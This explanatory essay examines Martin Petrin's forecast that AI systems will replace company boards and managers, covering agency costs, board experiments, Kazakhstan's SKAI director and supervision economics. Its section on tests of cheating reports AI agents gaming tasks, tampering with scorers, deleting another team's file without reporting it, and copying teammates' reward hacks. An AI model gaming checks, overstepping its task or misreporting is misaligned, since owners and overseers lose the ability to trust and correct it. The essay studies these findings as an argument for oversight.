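# Martin Petrin on fused boards and fused management in companies run by AI

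## How companies are led today, and why Petrin thinks AI could lead them

Martin Petrin, a scholar of company law, expects artificial intelligence (AI) to bring about fused boards and fused management in companies. In a fused board, one AI system does the work that several human directors now do together. In fused management, one AI system does the work of both the directors and the managers below them, so the two tiers disappear.

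A company could have a fused board without fused management. An AI board could supervise a human chief executive, much as a human board does now. The case for a fused board depends on whether software can match a group of people at making decisions. The case for fused management also depends on whether a company still gains much from having a separate body to watch its managers. Both arguments depend on the premise that AI can do what directors and managers do.

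### Shareholders, directors and managers

A company is a legal person, separate from the shareholders, who put money into it and own it through its shares. In most companies, the shareholders elect a board of directors and then take little part in running the business. The board makes the largest decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor or replace the chief executive, and supervises the managers. The managers (collectively, management) are the executives below the board who run the company day to day. Petrin calls this a two-tiered structure, meaning a board above managers. Lawyers also use "two-tier" for something different, the German system of two separate boards. When Petrin writes of "corporate management", he usually means both the board and the managers.

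Shareholders own the company but other people run it, which is called the separation of ownership and control. This separation creates agency costs, which are what owners lose because those who run the company may serve themselves, including the cost of monitoring them. For example, a chief executive imposes an agency cost by buying a rival mainly because bigger companies pay their chiefs more. The fees of the auditors who check the accounts are also an agency cost. In a 2018 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, Barnali Choudhury and Petrin wrote that the purpose of corporate governance is traditionally seen as reducing agency costs. The board is one of the main ways to do this.

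Directors owe their company legal duties of care and loyalty, which Petrin (2026) traces through several legal systems in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*. The duty of care concerns competence and effort. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they make a business decision. Statutes in Canada and the United Kingdom require reasonable care, diligence and skill. The duty of loyalty concerns motive. Directors must not act in bad faith or use their position to deal with the company for their own gain. Delaware courts also treat oversight as part of loyalty, so directors breach this duty if they consciously ignore information from their own control systems. If directors breach either duty, shareholders can often sue them on the company's behalf in a derivative action.

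### Petrin and his writings on AI

Petrin published the idea in 2019, when he was an associate professor at University College London. The full version is *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), an article in the *Columbia Business Law Review*. In its abstract, he presents the idea as a thought experiment. In April 2019 he posted a summary, *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. There he argues that AI could take over the management of companies, and "sooner than we might think", then assumes that it has done so and works out the consequences. He adds that he is describing current and possible developments and takes no position on whether they are desirable.

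Petrin restated the argument five years later, when he held a chair in corporate governance at the University of Western Ontario. *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation* (Petrin, 2024) revises a lecture he gave in Singapore in August 2023 and takes account of ChatGPT. He is more cautious here than in his earlier statement, writing that his research leans towards the view that AI can fully replace human managers, but that the path of AI's development remains uncertain.

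Petrin now holds a chair in the law and business schools at York University in Toronto. His 2026 working paper is mostly about who answers for the harm AI does, but he also discusses AI's role in directors' decisions. He writes that directors cannot replace their own judgment with AI today, but that systems may become so capable that the wisdom of keeping a human "decider" is open to question. In a short companion piece, Petrin (2026), *Corporate Accountability for AI*, he expects the personal contribution of any remaining human directors to fade into the background in the long run.

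### What the work consists of

Petrin tests whether AI could lead companies by listing what directors and managers do and asking which of those tasks it could take on. He divides the tasks into administrative work, which is routine and includes scheduling, allocating resources and reporting, and judgment work, which needs creative, analytical, strategic or interpersonal skill.

Petrin takes his figures for managers from a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, which covered 14 countries and 17 industries. Managers below board level spent 53% of their time on administrative coordination and control, 30% on problem solving and collaboration, 10% on strategy and innovation, and 7% on relations with other people. His figures for directors come from a survey by McKinsey, another consulting firm. The table gives McKinsey's figures and the share of each task that counts as judgment work under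 the assumptions in one of Petrin's footnotes.

| Directors' task | Share of time | Judgment work on Petrin's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 27% | 27% (all) |
| Performance management | 20% | 10% (half) |
| Organisation, culture and talent | 13% | 13% (all) |
| Investments and mergers | 12% | 6% (half) |
| Governance and compliance | 10% | 5% (half) |
| Risk management | 9% | 4.5% (half) |
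| Relations with shareholders and others | 9% | 9% (all) |
| Total | 100% | 74.5% |

Petrin puts the total at "approximately 72%", but these numbers and his assumptions give at least 74.5%. He counts all the time spent on strategy, organisation and relations as judgment work, which makes 49%. The other four tasks take up 51% of directors' time, and he writes that "at least half" of that is judgment work, which adds at least 25.5%.

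His figure for administrative work is inconsistent too. He concludes that AI can already handle, or soon will be able to handle, more than half of managers' duties and "approximately 20%" of the board's. But if 72% of board work is judgment, 28% is administrative, or 25.5% using the corrected sum. To reach 20%, he would have to count about three fifths of the four mixed tasks as judgment, which would raise the judgment share to 80%.

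These slips don't change his broad contrast. A bigger weakness is the assumption that half of the mixed tasks is judgment work, which nobody measured. The board's total falls to about 62% if the share is only a quarter, and rises to about 87% if it is three quarters. The decimals therefore mean very little, but boards still come out well above managers, whose judgment work is 47% on the Accenture figures.

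How managers and directors divide their hours is also limited evidence of whether AI could replace them. The time a task takes doesn't show how much it matters. A board may spend one afternoon on a takeover that settles the company's future and many more on routine reports. Software that reads the compliance file gives a director more time for strategy but doesn't replace the director. Routine work can also inform judgment, since a manager who puts together the monthly figures often learns from doing it where the business is weak.

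Automation would reach managers before directors, because administration makes up 53% of managers' work, although Petrin presents the fused board before fused management. Automating administration alone would fall far short of creating a fused board, since roughly three quarters of directors' work is not administrative. Petrin's premise therefore depends on whether AI can also do judgment work.

### Sceptics and believers

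Petrin finds no real dispute in the literature about administrative work, but he divides commentators on judgment work into "sceptics" and "believers". Sceptics hold that AI will help people to judge, and may reproduce part of what they do, but cannot decide independently, so people remain irreplaceable. The Accenture researchers are sceptics, though they were willing to hand administrative work to machines.

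Some writers think that AI can reproduce human judgment and then act on its own, but their predictions differ. Florian Möslein, a company lawyer, made the only one specifically about boards, writing in 2018 that technology would probably soon be able to replace directors. Richard and Daniel Susskind claimed that machines will replace human professionals in general in the long run. Others expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people in every area, which would include running a company.

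Petrin sides with the believers. His main reason in the 2019 summary is that he finds it harder to believe that humans will always be superior in some areas than to imagine machines that beat them at every task. This is a good argument against sceptics who say that such machines will never exist. It is weaker against those who say they are at least forty years away, because it gives no date, and the ease of imagining something is weak evidence that it will happen soon.

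Petrin also argues, in the abstract of the 2019 article, that AI already generates and suggests expert decisions, and that it is "not an insurmountable step" from there to making them. This is partly right, because if a board adopts every recommendation its software makes, taking away its vote changes nothing about what the company does. But human review is useful in the cases where directors would overrule the software. The argument therefore depends on how often directors overrule a good system and turn out to be right, and Petrin offers no evidence on that.

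By 2024 Petrin could also cite some early experiments. In one, two strategy specialists asked ChatGPT for disruptive business ideas for a large European transport provider. It proposed a personalised planning app, a ride-sharing service, a hyperloop and a delivery service for smart luggage. A group of executives had come up with much the same ideas in a workshop, but the specialists still concluded that it takes experienced strategists to get the full benefit of the tool. In another experiment, a US professor submitted answers to a standard test of creative thinking from GPT-4 and from business students, and compared the scores with those of 2,700 college students. GPT-4 placed in the top 1% for both the number and the originality of its ideas.

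Both experiments tested the ability to generate ideas. Directors mostly choose among managers' proposals, using incomplete information and other people's money, and the experiments did not test that. The models were also very old by the standards of late 2026, so the results do not show the most that AI can do.

### The 2019 forecast and what AI can do now

Citing AI experts, Petrin wrote in 2019 that highly advanced machine intelligence could exist in 20 to 30 years, or between 2039 and 2049. He offered this as a sign that management by machine might be closer than people thought.

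Since then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has developed a measure of progress called the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works for two hours.

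On METR's original plot, the time horizon of leading models, meaning the length of task they could complete, doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. In a November 2026 update that added far longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty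 in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The forecast that Petrin cited now looks slow for work of this kind. But METR's tasks come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are very different from company leadership. METR itself warns that a long horizon does not mean an AI can automate whole jobs. Its tasks suit someone with little background, such as a new hire, whereas professionals draw on years of context. Horizons also vary greatly between fields, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no measure of success that a computer can score. These cautions all apply to directors, probably more strongly than to programmers.

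The November update includes some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But the test designs are improving. METR rates those of newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar".

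One reason for the gap, according to Newsroom America, is that much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds. This works best where a computer can check success automatically, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Company strategy has both problems, since the results of a merger can take years to appear and even then people argue about whether it helped. But human directors learn from the same slow and limited feedback, so the standard an AI system would have to beat may be lower in the boardroom than in programming.

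Petrin's premise therefore looks safe for the administrative half of managers' work. For the judgment work of boards it looks plausible, but how well AI can do that work is largely unmeasured. METR built its new tasks to track how far AI can speed up AI research, so evidence about directors has to come from putting AI systems in the directors' place and comparing what they decide.

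## Fused boards: one system in place of many directors

Petrin expects fused boards to arrive gradually. As AI takes over more of the directors' tasks, the board shrinks. Eventually, Petrin wrote in 2024, a single AI system replaces the remaining directors, and its makers code it to reproduce the results that companies now get from a diverse and independent group. Shareholders could still appoint the system, much as they elect directors today. They could also switch to another system, such as one that takes more or less risk.

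In his 2019 summary, Petrin says that the last step, the disappearance of the board of several members, will come once AI can replicate the benefits of group decision-making and exceed both the speed and the quality of human decisions. Speed is easy to achieve, since software can read a pack of board papers in minutes and run at any hour. The benefits of a group are harder to replicate, because a group can be right much more often than any of its members.

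### What nine directors add to one

The following example is this reference's own, not Petrin's. Nine directors vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a rival, and each of them is right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that one director's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least five of the nine are right, and the chance of that is

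P = Σ C(9,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), summed from k = 5 to k = 9, which is about 0.73.

So the board is right about 73% of the time, although no director is right more than 60% of the time. If nine copies of one AI system, also right 60% of the time, all make the same mistakes, every vote is unanimous and the majority is still right only 60% of the time. To match this board, a single system would have to be right about 73% of the time on its own, considerably more often than any of the directors it replaces.

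Real directors' errors are correlated because they read the same papers, usually written by the managers they supervise, and hear each other's opinions before they vote. A fused system therefore needs less accuracy to match a real board. Suppose that on half of all questions the nine directors follow the chair, who is also right 60% of the time. The board's accuracy then falls to about 67%. The case for a fused board is strongest where the human directors already tend to make the same judgments.

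The example leaves out what directors do besides voting. They question managers, improve proposals and sometimes notice that nobody has asked the right question, so a test of AI in the boardroom has to cover the discussion too.

### The INSEAD and Wharton experiment

The most direct test so far comes from *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* by Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025), researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton. They compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI agents on the same business case. According to INSEAD's summary of the paper, the AI agents followed standard board procedure and talked to each other without human help, using a structured memory.

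Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes the scoring. The boards had the same agenda for a two-hour meeting, and independent experts and AI assessors then judged each board's work on eight criteria:

- quality of the decisions
- how easily a company could implement them
- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- a fair and inclusive process
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

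The AI board did better on almost all of them. Assessors complained that the human boards discussed options without settling on a strategy, rarely turned strategy into concrete targets and had hardly engaged with the papers. The AI board cited figures from the documents, reconciled discrepancies between them and attached next steps to its decisions. It did worse on the informal and interpersonal aspects of governance, such as building trust.

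This is good evidence that AI can run an orderly and well-informed board meeting, but much weaker evidence that it makes better decisions, because no company carried the decisions out and nobody knows which would have worked. Some of the criteria also favour language models, which can easily quote a document they have just read. The human boards were formed only for the exercise, so their members lacked the knowledge of the company and of each other that long-serving directors have. There was also only one AI board, which gives little idea of how much the result would vary with another model or another case.

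The AI board was also a group of agents, whereas Petrin envisions a single system. If the agents all ran on one model, their debate could still improve a plan, but they would tend to miss the same things. The researchers conclude that AI boards won't replace human ones but are already useful for rehearsing discussions and stress-testing options. Yakubovich told Stern that he couldn't see when anyone would be sure that AI would act without major mistakes, and that a single mistake can escalate quickly.

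A separate study, NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, did check AI judgments against what happened. In a tournament held before anyone knew the results, leading AI models and experienced people forecast which new ventures would succeed, and the models did significantly better. Forecasting is a large part of deciding on an investment or a merger, so this supports the "quality" half of Petrin's condition more directly than the boardroom experiment does. Directors must also decide what the company's goals should be, which a forecast doesn't settle.

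### AI "directors" and "chief executives" so far

Petrin opens his 2024 article with five cases of organisations announcing that AI had joined their leadership. He warns that such stories "tend to be overstated", and the details of the cases support this.

The best known is Vital, an algorithm that the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said it had appointed to its board in 2014. The firm claimed that Vital had a full vote and had already approved several investments. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) point out in *Self-Driving Corporations?* that it was legally only an observer. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, told Kahn (2019), in *Learning to love the bot*, that Vital served mostly as a veto, and that the firm didn't invest if Vital spotted red flags. By then the firm had changed its focus and stopped using it. Brian Uzzi, a business professor, told Kahn that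 few others had followed because companies make too few big strategic decisions to train an algorithm on. Today's general-purpose models don't need to learn from one company's past decisions, but the shortage of such decisions also makes it hard to check whether the models' advice is good.

None of Petrin's other cases involved a board:

- **Einstein (Salesforce).** The chief executive of this California software company regularly brought Einstein, an AI system, to his weekly management meetings. It once reportedly cut into a presentation with a forecast that an executive would miss their targets. This was a forecasting tool with an unusually prominent place at the table.
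- **Alicia T (Tieto).** In 2016 this Finnish software company named an AI system a full member of the management team of one new business unit. Staff could talk to it and ask it questions.
- **ChatGPT (CS India).** This youth organisation declared ChatGPT its chief executive in 2023 and expected it to oversee daily operations and steer growth. Petrin reports the announcement and the expectations, but no results.
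- **ChatGPT (AIsthetic Apparel).** João Ferrão dos Santos, a Portuguese entrepreneur, offered ChatGPT $1,000 and an hour of his time each day, and told it to create the most profitable company it could. It proposed an online shop for AI-designed clothing. Dos Santos carried out the plan and remained free to ignore it.

In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, gave a non-voting observer seat on its board to Aiden Insight, an AI system made by the technology company G42. Axios' *AI shakes up corporate boards* (2024) reports that G42 promised real-time insights to "guide decisions" during meetings.

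### SKAI and the vote in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state holding company, went further. The government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), published the following week, described SKAI as an independent director with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008.

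*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes SKAI's first meeting. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the year's total would be well above plan. A finance department could have supplied the same figures. According to Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026), the fund's chief executive says that SKAI "voted on all the items". But SKAI joined six human directors, so its vote could change a result only if they split evenly.

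The validity of SKAI's vote is doubtful. Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to be a director. The fund replied to a shareholders' association that a special law on the fund lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, finds this unconvincing because that law covers who elects the directors, not who is eligible. He also sees a practical problem with absentee votes, which directors cast by signing a ballot. If a person signs for SKAI, that may amount to delegating a director's job, which the law forbids. This matters because 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee ones, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The page also lists SKAI as taking part in six of the board's seven meetings after its election.

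Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court strikes down a decision because SKAI took part. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator has since said the appointment breaks national law, and that SKAI stays on the board as a pilot. Its future is also uncertain for other reasons. The authorities detained the chief executive who introduced it in November 2026, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The president has now ordered proposals for reforming the whole fund within a month, according to Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*.

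### The rule that directors must be human

Kazakhstan's rule is common. *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation* (Bruner, 2020) quotes Delaware's version, under which a board has one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Petrin notes that most jurisdictions today would not allow a non-human director.

Delaware's wording leaves some room for a fused board because it already permits a board with a single director, though that director must be a person. A company could therefore have one human director who takes advice from one AI system, and this arrangement would be unlawful only if the director stopped exercising any judgment.

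Petrin calls these rules "largely incompatible" with an AI-controlled board and presumes that policymakers will remove them in due course. That depends on politics as well as technology, and there are good reasons to keep the rules even if AI becomes the better decision-maker. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that once companies can run themselves, a requirement for human directors will serve mainly to make sure that somebody is responsible for overseeing them. A court can hold a human director personally liable, but not software. Bruner argues that how companies use AI is a policy choice that depends on what we think companies are for, and that the technology won't settle it. Delaware has announced plans for a separate kind of company that AI would direct, which suggests that lawmakers may make exceptions before they repeal the general rule.

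### AI directors beside human ones

Zhaoyi Li, a legal scholar, proposes a different design in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, a 2024 law review article. She would add AI systems to boards as independent directors, always in a minority. According to Heminway's (2026) review, *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, the law would no longer require every director to be a natural person, but it would require a certain number of human directors. It would also set the AI directors' terms and voting rights and let shareholders sue them. Li hopes this would reduce agency costs and make boards more independent.

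Suppose that in the nine-director example, an AI system replaces one director and is right 73% of the time, as often as the whole human board. If its errors are independent of the other directors', the mixed board is right about 76% of the time, more often than either the humans or the AI alone. Once the system is right more than about 77% of the time, it does better alone, because the eight weaker directors outvote it too often. Even then, the board could do better by giving the AI's vote more weight than by dismissing the humans. So matching a human board is not enough to justify replacing it. Petrin's fused board needs a system so accurate that people add almost nothing, or so much cheaper and faster that the lost accuracy doesn't matter.

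This argument depends on AI and people making different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. Christian Stadler and Martin Reeves, the strategists who had asked ChatGPT for transport ideas, later spent a year bringing AI into a company's executive team meetings. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, they conclude that AI is a valuable team member because it differs from humans.

IoD NZ's *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026) gives a more detailed case. Brandon Hutcheson, a technology executive, described how a family-owned European company brought AI into its board meetings without giving it a vote. The system showed directors how much each of them spoke and how quickly they agreed. Within four meetings, the two most talkative directors went from doing nearly two thirds of the talking to well under half.

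The board was also considering a €140 million plan to automate two plants. The AI traced the directors' reluctance to a project that had failed 20 years earlier, but it missed how much the local town depended on the plant for jobs. A director noticed this, and the board changed the rollout. This is Hutcheson's own account of one unnamed company, so it illustrates the argument but does little to prove it.

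Resnick strongly supports Li's claim about independence in *The Independence Illusion*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog. He argues that human directors can never be truly independent, because they owe their seats to the managers they monitor and move in the same social circles. His example is the payments company Block, whose board agreed to pay $300 million for a struggling music service owned by a friend of its chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A court called it a terrible business decision but dismissed the shareholders' suit, because friendship alone is not a disabling conflict under Delaware law. An AI director has no friends to please, and although critics object that it would inherit its designers' biases, Resnick replies that people can audit and correct software, which they cannot do with a friendship.

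He is right that software is easier to test. A company could give an AI director the same deal twice, once with the seller's name removed, and compare the answers. But an AI system can depend on managers even if it has no personal attachment to them. If the chief executive's staff choose the supplier, write the instructions and decide which documents the system receives, they have more control over it than over any human director. Li's own list of objections includes the dangers that AI's objectivity is illusory and that human directors will give its opinion too much weight. Heminway, who sits on boards herself, is not persuaded to recommend an AI board member to any of them.

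### How boards use AI in late 2026

Most boards have only recently reached the first stage of Petrin's sequence, in which AI takes over tasks. When researchers interviewed more than 50 board leaders from large companies in mid-2024, very few had made AI part of their boardroom work, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*.

By November 2026, Birchall reports, directors were using AI mainly to summarise board papers and tidy up minutes. Lloyds Banking Group had become the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. In more ambitious uses, one chief executive has AI play an activist investor, and a director at another company asks it to argue against every acquisition. The head of Diligent, which sells boardroom software, expects AI specialists to reduce boards' reliance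 on outside advisers, so AI may affect consultants before it affects directors. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls this "very uncommon".

Chief executives seem keener. Huseby (2026) reports in *Governance in the Age of AI Leadership* that, in a 2025 poll of more than 500 chief executives, 94% believed AI could offer advice at least as good as that of one or more of their directors. A chief executive needs only one weak director to believe this, and chief executives are not neutral about directors, who can dismiss them.

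Freebairn also worries that AI will become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand. In the nine-director example, the board reaches 73% accuracy because its members make different mistakes. If all nine ask the same system and accept its answer, the board is only as accurate as the system. The company would still be paying nine directors, but its board would have the main weakness of a fused board.

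## Fused management: the end of the split between board and managers

A fused board would still supervise the managers below it. Petrin expects this supervision to disappear as well, once AI does the work of both managers and directors.

### Petrin's two reasons

The first reason is lower agency costs. In Petrin's view, boards exist mainly to stop managers from serving themselves at the owners' expense. Software has no salary to raise and gets no prestige from running a bigger company. Petrin argues that if it is properly programmed, agency costs will fall so far that monitoring managers becomes "far less important or even obsolete".

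The second reason is time. Most directors of large companies work part-time, so they cannot run the business themselves, and they divide even the work of supervising it among themselves. An AI system does not have this limit and could assess a takeover and plan next week's deliveries on the same afternoon.

An AI system with unlimited time could both manage a company and supervise its management, but it could equally well spend all its time supervising another system. Unlimited time is therefore not a reason to combine the two jobs, and the case for abolishing the second tier depends on agency costs. Petrin is careful to write that AI "can" be free of the conflicts of interest that affect human managers, which leaves open whether it will be.

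Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, cite evidence that boards, besides monitoring, advise chief executives and mediate between different types of shareholders. An AI manager may need no advice, but the company's shareholders will still disagree. If a founding family wants dividends and an investment fund wants growth, a system perfectly loyal to "the shareholders" would still need a way to choose between them.

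### When a board is worth its cost

The following example is this reference's own. A board costs a company 2 million a year and prevents half of the 10 million that the managers' self-interest would otherwise cost the owners. The board is worth keeping because it saves 5 million, more than twice its cost.

Now suppose AI replaces the managers, and the loss from self-interest falls to 1 million. The board then saves only half a million, so the owners would be better off without it. But the AI can also lose money through its own errors or by pursuing badly specified aims. If these add 8 million in losses and the board can prevent half of that too, the board is again worth keeping.

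| Who manages (figures in millions) | Loss without a board | Loss the board prevents | Cost of the board | Net gain from the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human managers | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI with few conflicts | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| AI with few conflicts, plus errors and misdirected aims | 9 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

A board is worth its cost when it prevents losses greater than that cost. With a loss of 9 million, it needs to prevent only about 22%. Human directors might not manage even that when overseeing a very capable system, because experience with self-serving executives does little to prepare them to find a subtle error in a forecast.

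AI also makes supervision cheaper. If a second AI system could do the board's job for 0.2 million, it would be worth having even in the middle row, where it would prevent a loss of half a million. Falling costs could therefore lead companies to keep two tiers and use AI in both. This works only if the supervising system makes different mistakes from the managing one, so a company would probably want them from different developers. Petrin's reasons for fused management don't rule out this alternative.

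### Whether an AI manager is free of conflicts

Petrin cites a 2018 article, co-written by the Oxford law professor Luca Enriques, which suggests that AI may greatly reduce agency costs. On the other side, he cites Enriques and Zetzsche's *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), which criticises the habit of comparing supposedly perfect machines with fallible people. They argue that even well-programmed technology does not remove conflicts of interest, because the person who selects or controls it may have one. For example, a chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit could choose a system that neglects research. They add that over-confidence in the technology may make agency problems worse in the short term.

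Armour and Eidenmüller are more hopeful about routine decisions, which software carries out faithfully. But they expect new agency costs among the people who set up and test the systems. As fewer people take part in decisions, each remaining choice affects more of the company, so oversight at the top becomes harder and more important.

Both objections are strongest while human managers still choose the software. Complete fused management would eliminate those managers, but someone would still have to choose and configure the system.

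A conflict can also enter through the training data. *AI in Corporate Governance* (Nikolov, Schürhoff and Wagner 2025) describes a machine trained on companies' investment and financial decisions. It learned from the managers to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, which is roughly what the money they invest really costs the company. A system with that bias would tend to approve too many projects, although it gains nothing from them. The same risk applies to any system that learns from a company's past decisions, as SKAI does in Kazakhstan. The researchers also developed a measure of how far managers depart from shareholder value, which could help correct the bias.

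### What tests of cheating show

AI agents sometimes cheat even when nobody has given them a reason to. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks, using 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

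Faisal reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The individual figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The owners of an agent that cheats in this way can lose just as they do when employees fake their results, even though the agent isn't enriching itself. Enriques and Zetzsche open their article with the American bank Wells Fargo, which admitted opening some 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge. The accounts inflated its reported earnings, and the scandal cost it more than $4.5 billion. They note that technology could have caught the fraud only if it had access to data from the sales operation. A fused system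 would have that access, an advantage over a distant board. But it would also have set the sales targets, so it would be checking its own work.

Gray Swan's results therefore count against any general premise that AI managers are trustworthy agents, though the lowest rates suggest that some might be. The results are weak evidence of how often an AI system would cheat while running a company. The rate depends on how often the work offers a tempting shortcut, and a company's leaders make long chains of decisions whose results may take years to appear. One set of false accounts could also do more damage than hundreds of small cheats. The published rates also don't compare the models with human managers, who sometimes cheat as well.

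A company run by AI would probably also use many agents at once, and tests of single agents can miss how agents behave together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

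The result about rejected cheats is the most worrying one for fused management. It suggests that a system can't rely on its own reviewers to stop bad conduct by catching it, at least while other agents can still see the cheat. An outside supervisor that only rejected bad work would face the same problem, so it would need the power to remove the cheat from the record or replace the agents.

### What shareholders would control

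Under fused management, shareholders could choose the system, just as they could choose a fused board. They still wouldn't run the company, so ownership and control would remain separate. They would influence the company mainly by setting the system's goals, including how much risk it should take.

Petrin expects AI to need highly specific targets, which would push companies to define their aims more clearly and follow their mission statements more strictly. He sees this as an opportunity to pursue the interests of several groups at once, such as shareholders, employees and customers, because AI copes well with complexity and could find the best result within set limits. Maximising shareholders' wealth as the only goal might then become obsolete.

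The hard part is deciding how much each group's interests count. Suppose (again this reference's own example) that one plan earns 10 million but cuts 100 jobs, and another earns 8 million and cuts none. The second plan costs 20,000 per job saved. A system can find both plans and calculate that figure, but it can't choose between them until somebody specifies whether saving a job is worth 20,000. Human directors can avoid naming a price, but a system with specific targets needs one, or a rule that implies one. Shareholders who were happy with a vague mission statement may then find that they disagree.

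Armour and Eidenmüller expect the debate about AI and company law to centre on goal-setting in the medium term. If shareholders set the goals, AI will not make them more generous. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, writes that AI gives companies new opportunities to maximise profit, and that people increasingly associate it with the displacement of employees. Petrin's claim is plausible as an account of what AI could do, but whether companies would use it that way depends on who sets the goals.

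Precise targets also make cheating easier, because an agent can meet a target as worded without achieving its purpose. Shareholders would need to test a system for this before appointing it and keep checking afterwards. In a large company, thousands of people with small stakes can't easily do that together, which is also why managers are hard to monitor today. They would probably appoint a few experts to compare systems, draft the goals and recommend a replacement when necessary. This committee would be a second tier, though it could be much smaller than today's board.

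### The companies that supply the AI

Most companies would rent the AI system that ran them, because as Petrin points out, businesses usually get AI by subscribing to a provider's cloud service. He adds that they then start to share authority with the provider, and they have little or no control over its algorithms. A provider that trains a system on a company's data may also keep the improvements at almost no cost, and many companies lack the bargaining power to prevent this.

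In *AI, New Technologies, and Corporate Governance*, a September 2024 post, Petrin writes that only parties outside the company have authority over some aspects of such a system. He was discussing uses such as customer service and data analysis, but with fused management, the provider could change how a company is led by updating a model. If several competitors rented the same system, one update would change how all of them are led.

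The provider has interests of its own, such as selling more computing power. It would be an agent that shareholders depend on but never elected, which is close to the problem that fused management is supposed to remove. Shareholders could threaten to switch providers, but the threat is weak if the current provider holds most of what the system has learned about the business.

Petrin recommends that critical functions that depend on outsiders stay under effective oversight, and that regulators promote fair access to AI. This is good advice but hard to combine with fused management. A provider's own system can't credibly oversee the provider, so someone else in the company would have to.

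### Boards while managers are still human

Human chief executives will work with AI for some time before fused management arrives. Ferreira and Li model how this affects the way boards monitor and advise them.

In the model, a company has a chief executive and a board of one director. The executive makes an effort to find a problem, such as a possible deal to assess. The problem's difficulty x is a random number between 0 and 1. The executive's knowledge z is also random, and nobody knows it at the start. The executive can solve the problem if x ≤ z, and a solved problem is worth 1 to the company. The director can solve any problem, but helping takes attention away from compliance, so the expected value falls to 1 − η, where η is the chance that this distraction destroys the gain.

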